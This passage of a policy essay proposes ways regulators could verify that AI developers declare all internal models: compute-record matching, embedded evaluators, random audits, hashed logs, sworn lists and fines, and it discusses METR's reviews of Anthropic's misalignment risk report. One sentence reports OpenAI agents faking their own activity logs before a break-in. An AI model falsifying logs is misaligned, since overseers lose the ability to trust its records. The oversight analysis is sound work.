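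Public versions of notices should have a similar rule. SB 53 already lets developers redact their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that removed the stress-test result from a notice would have to mark the gap and give the reason. Readers would then know that the authority had seen a result that was withheld from them.

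Delay can protect most of the rest, because information about a new model is most valuable to competitors in the first few months and loses value once they have models that are just as good. Kaplan revealed Anthropic's August model about four months later and its November model within about five weeks. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in publishing the company's figures on training computation but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

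A reasonable default would be to publish the redacted notice when the company releases the model, or six months after first internal use if that comes sooner. The notice for Tern 4 would come out at its launch on 12 June, or on 24 July if Larkmoor cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own engineers.

Sometimes six months would be too soon to publish a notice, for example if it revealed that a model could break a widely used form of encryption and engineers were still replacing that encryption. The authority could then extend the delay, but it should publish the number of extensions it grants. Otherwise, an exception meant for dangerous models could become routine for all models without the public noticing.

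## How could a regulator check that notices are complete?

Larkmoor, the fictional developer in the sample notice, told California that its staff use two models, Tern 3 and Tern 4. An official reading the notice couldn't tell whether the staff also use a third.

The official also can't demand documents about a model without knowing that it exists. Kwon and Casper argue that under the federal bill of September 2025, this problem could let a company run a powerful internal model unlawfully for years. Nobody outside the company would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

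The problem is easier to manage if the authority already knows the developer. A company that spends $500 million a year on AI research is much harder to hide than one of its models. The authority could ask every such company to list all the models its staff use, and the request wouldn't have to name any of them. The authority would then need a way to check the answers.

### Matching other people's records

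Michigan found unreported amputations by comparing employers' reports with those from hospitals. For AI, the closest equivalent to a hospital is a cloud provider that rents computers to the developer, or a contractor that tests the developer's models.

Each quarter, cloud providers could tell the authority how many hours of AI chip time each large developer had used. Contractors could send the code names of the models they had tested and the dates of the tests. The authority would then compare both sets of records with the developers' notices.

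Suppose Larkmoor rents all its computers from one provider. Each chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so training Tern 4 with 3 × 10^26 operations took about 208 million chip-hours.

| Larkmoor's computing, July 2027 to March 2028 | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total, from the provider | 350 million |
| Training Tern 4, calculated from the notice | 208 million |
| Running models for customers and staff, according to Larkmoor | 60 million |
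| Unexplained | 82 million |

The unexplained hours would be enough to train another model using about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A contractor also reports testing a Larkmoor model called Heron in February, but Heron does not appear in any notice.

There may be an innocent explanation. Heron could be an updated version of Tern 4 that hasn't changed enough to need a new notice, and the missing hours could have gone to failed training runs and thousands of small experiments. But the official can now ask about a specific name, month and amount of computing.

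This method would work best for large models that a company trains from scratch. Training a model with 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 2% of Larkmoor's total, which could easily go unnoticed among the experiments. A company could also greatly improve an existing model by training it further with relatively little extra computing.

Some developers, such as Google, own their data centres, so no independent provider could report on them. A regulator could use chip makers' sales records to estimate roughly the most computing such a company could do, but not to find out what it did. Even a separate provider may not be fully independent. Microsoft, for example, rents computers to OpenAI and owns part of the company.

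Kwon and Casper suggest that notice obligations could instead begin once a developer has used a certain amount of computation to run a model internally. They think this would be harder to game than a rule based on what the model does, though it might not track risk very well. A regulator could at least use a computing provider's records to check whether the developer's figures were plausible.

Contractors' records would have been useful in July 2026, when one contractor, Irregular, knew about breaches at several developers. A duty on contractors to report would have to override the confidentiality clauses in their agreements. Developers might respond by doing all their testing in-house, which would leave the authority with fewer records and the developers with less outside advice. Requiring some outside testing would reduce this risk.

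No authority is publicly known to match computing records against AI developers' notices. Doing so would be a fairly cheap first step, because computing providers already measure their customers' use to bill them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models, according to a passage quoted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made such embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, and testing and auditing another.

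A resident evaluator could check a notice by comparing the menu of models that engineers use with the models the company has declared. This would probably reveal a widely used undeclared model within days. It could miss one that ten people use on a separate system, especially if the company didn't give the evaluator access to that system.

Anthropic has begun to try this. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

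Karpf, responding to the September proposal, doubts that evaluators can be independent on these terms. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

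The November proposal partly answers this objection, because a company couldn't withdraw access that the law required. Karpf's point about pay is harder to answer. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thinks an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the person at the next desk will eventually apply to work there. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but they could still want a job there.

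The field is also small, so an evaluator may have to write a critical report about a future employer. People credited on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI. These moves don't prove bias, and Cal OES needs people who understand frontier models.

The government could pay the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess models. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Kwon and Casper note that inspectors at nuclear plants see monitoring data in real time, and evaluators could do the same. The law should also let evaluators report an undeclared model directly to the authority without the developer's approval.

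### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The reviews show how much outsiders can learn about a company that cooperates. The report's August edition covers models as of 15 July, including an internal one called "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

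In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. They relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

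This result is useful because a reader of the public version could not have discovered the weakness. But Jurkovic and colleagues couldn't check whether the report covered every model. They could consider Model 2 because Anthropic had included it. There is no sign that staff were also using a "Model 3" that the company had left out, but a review based only on Anthropic's report would not have found one.

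Reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) found that the February edition of Anthropic's report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR said it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field. Many people could have reported this because Opus 4.6 had been released, but a lack of public reports would be almost no evidence about an internal model.

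METR had much better access for its next review. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its related assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about what it meant.

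Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or reject, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to asking auditors whether a model is safe. It is a much weaker objection to asking them whether a company's list of models is complete, because an auditor can find out whether engineers are using Heron without being able to measure that risk.

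An assessment like this can cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model at release. Periodic assessments would also suit checks on notices, since a purely internal model has no release date.

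### Random audits

Auditors who visit only occasionally could check a random sample of records, but they would need to draw it from a source other than Larkmoor's own list of models. Checking models picked from that list would show whether its entries were accurate, but it would not reveal any models missing from the list.

Regulators should start from the computers rather than the notices, by choosing a chip and an hour at random and asking what was running. Financial auditors do something similar when they take a delivery record from the warehouse and look for the matching entry in the accounts.

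If Heron used all 82 million unexplained chip-hours, or 23% of the total, auditors making ten random picks would have about a 93% chance of selecting it at least once. For a model that used 1% of the chip-hours, they would need about 300 picks for a 95% chance. They would be less likely to find a rarely used model, which could still be dangerous.

Auditors who check the right hour could still miss an undisclosed test if the log for that hour falsely lists "Tern 4". They would need to inspect the file that was running, or at least test whether somebody had changed the log. They would also need to know about all of the company's computers, and providers' bills and chip makers' sales records could help with that too.

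Kwon and Casper list continuous logging and periodic inspections among the ways to oversee models that keep changing. They warn that more intensive checks would put a greater burden on companies, and that the authority would need people who could interpret what they saw. Illinois's safety audits, which begin in 2028, may show whether there are enough people with that skill.

### Fingerprints for models and logs

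Auditors could detect some false records with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code calculated from a computer file. It would work like this:

1. Larkmoor puts the file containing Tern 4's weights through a standard public formula, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters.
2. Larkmoor sends the code to the authority, which records the date. The weights never leave the company, and nobody can reconstruct them from the code.
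3. A year later, an inspector visits Larkmoor and puts its stored copy of Tern 4 through the same formula.
4. If the two codes match, the file hasn't changed. If Larkmoor has altered even one number in it, the codes will be completely different.

Larkmoor could do the same with its logs every night, and include the previous night's code in each new log. If someone went back in June and deleted an entry from 3 March, the code for 3 March would no longer match, nor would any later code, because each depends on the one before. The authority would already have the original codes, so Larkmoor couldn't replace them without the authority noticing.

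A spy who obtained the code for a short, predictable log could guess the contents and check each guess with the public formula. Larkmoor could prevent this by adding a long random number to the log before calculating the code and keeping the number secret until an inspection.

A matching fingerprint proves that a record has not changed since the filing date, but not that the record was true. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs before the Hugging Face break-in came to light. If an agent writes a false entry at noon and the company calculates the fingerprint at midnight, the false entry will pass every later check.

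A regulator also can't use fingerprints to discover a model that the company never filed. Heron has no code until somebody puts its file through the formula. If nobody does, the authority will have valid codes for Tern 3 and Tern 4, and nothing in them will show that a third is missing.

If an inspector finds Heron on one of Larkmoor's computers, Heron's fingerprint won't match any on file, so Larkmoor can't claim that Heron is the version of Tern 4 it declared in January. For this to work, Larkmoor would have to file a new fingerprint each time it updated a model, even if the change was too small to require a new notice. Otherwise, an updated version of a declared model would look just like an undeclared model. A computer could file the fingerprints automatically at almost no cost.

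Chrome accepts a public website's security certificate only with proof that someone has submitted it to public logs, so a certificate that nobody submitted is of little use. Data centre operators could similarly refuse to run a large model unless its fingerprint was on file with a regulator. This would be much harder to enforce, because a developer that owned its data centre could switch off the check. No frontier developer is publicly known to file fingerprints of its internal models with a regulator.

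### Questions under oath

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information without waiting for a notice. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The FTC had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

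These powers can get around the circular problem because an investigator can ask an open question. An executive who is asked under oath which models the staff have used since January has to name Heron, even if the investigator has never heard of it. The investigator can also check the answer against documents, since even a company that left Heron out of its notices would probably have emails about it.

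The FTC needs a legal reason to investigate, and in this case it is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. If no customer uses an internal model, the company might not be deceiving any consumers, so the FTC would probably need some connection to the public, such as a false claim by the company about how it tests its models. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the agency, who thinks it could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. So far, there is no public sign that the subpoenas have revealed an undeclared model.

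An investigation is also a slow way to check a routine list. A notification law could instead require every covered developer to send a complete list once a year, signed by a senior officer under penalty of perjury. The authority wouldn't need to suspect a developer before asking for its list. California already requires this kind of signature on its lists of autonomous test vehicles.

Kwon and Casper suggest making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent a company's internal models. This could deter an executive even if the company could easily afford a fine. But it wouldn't help if the executive didn't know about the model. Microsoft's spokesman, for example, may not have known about the GPT-4 test in India when he denied it. The law should require the executive to search the company's computing records before signing a notice, so that not having looked is no excuse.

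### How large would a fine have to be?

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company had a 20% chance of getting caught hiding a model, its expected fine would be at most $200,000.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. That is about $185 million a day, or $200,000 roughly every minute and a half. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but a $200,000 fine would have little effect on a company of this size.

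| Maximum fine | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Time in which Anthropic took in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | $200,000 | 1.5 minutes |
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| 3% of annual revenue, or about $2 billion | 20% | About $410 million | 2 days |

Better detection would do little to deter a large developer if the maximum fine stayed at $1 million. Suppose filing a notice would delay a new model by one day, and the model would increase Anthropic's revenue by 1%. The delay would cost about $1.85 million, so a company that cared only about money would hide the model even if it were certain to get caught.

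The last row assumes a fine proportional to revenue, one of Kwon and Casper's options. The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. The $2 billion figure assumes Anthropic's revenue stays at its third-quarter level for a year.

A laboratory that sells nothing would pay nothing if the fine were 3% of revenue. The fine should therefore be based on research spending if that is higher than revenue. The hypothetical laboratory in the previous section, which has no revenue but spends $3 billion a year on research, could then face a fine of $90 million.

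Kwon and Casper also mention stopping a company from releasing models until it can show that it complies with the rules on internal models. This could cost a company more than a fine if it was about to launch a product. However, it would hurt customers waiting for the product, and it would have no effect on a company that never planned to release anything.

Large fines should be for deliberate concealment. It would be unreasonable to fine a company $2 billion because one engineer used a trial model's code a day before the company filed its notice. Late or careless notices could carry a much smaller fine that grows with each day of delay, as NHTSA's fine for late crash reports does.

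Large fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Suppose Larkmoor's lawyers discover in June that a team has been using Heron since January. If the company expects the same fine whether it reports this or the authority finds out, it has a good financial reason to keep quiet and hope it isn't caught.

A discount on the fine would encourage companies to report voluntarily only if it was large enough. If the chance of detection is *p*, a company that stays silent expects to pay *p* times the full fine, while one that reports pays the reduced fine for certain. Reporting is cheaper only if the discount is greater than 1 − *p*. With a 20% chance of detection, the discount has to be more than 80%. If the discount were only 50%, Larkmoor would pay $500,000 by reporting, compared with an expected $200,000 by staying silent.

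Competition authorities often go further and waive the whole fine for the first member of a cartel to confess. The same could work for an undeclared model if the company reported it within, say, ten days of discovering it and before the authority asked about it. The waiver shouldn't cover companies that repeatedly fail to declare models or that hid the model deliberately.

If the chance of detection rose to 50%, any penalty discount above half would be enough to make self-reporting worthwhile. Computing records, auditors and employees could all raise that chance. Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source of information about violations. Stronger protection for those employees would therefore make companies more willing to report themselves.

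Leniency would be particularly useful just after one company has disclosed a problem, as OpenAI did in July 2026. An authority could then give all developers 30 days to search their records and report without a fine, and let them add anything they found later.
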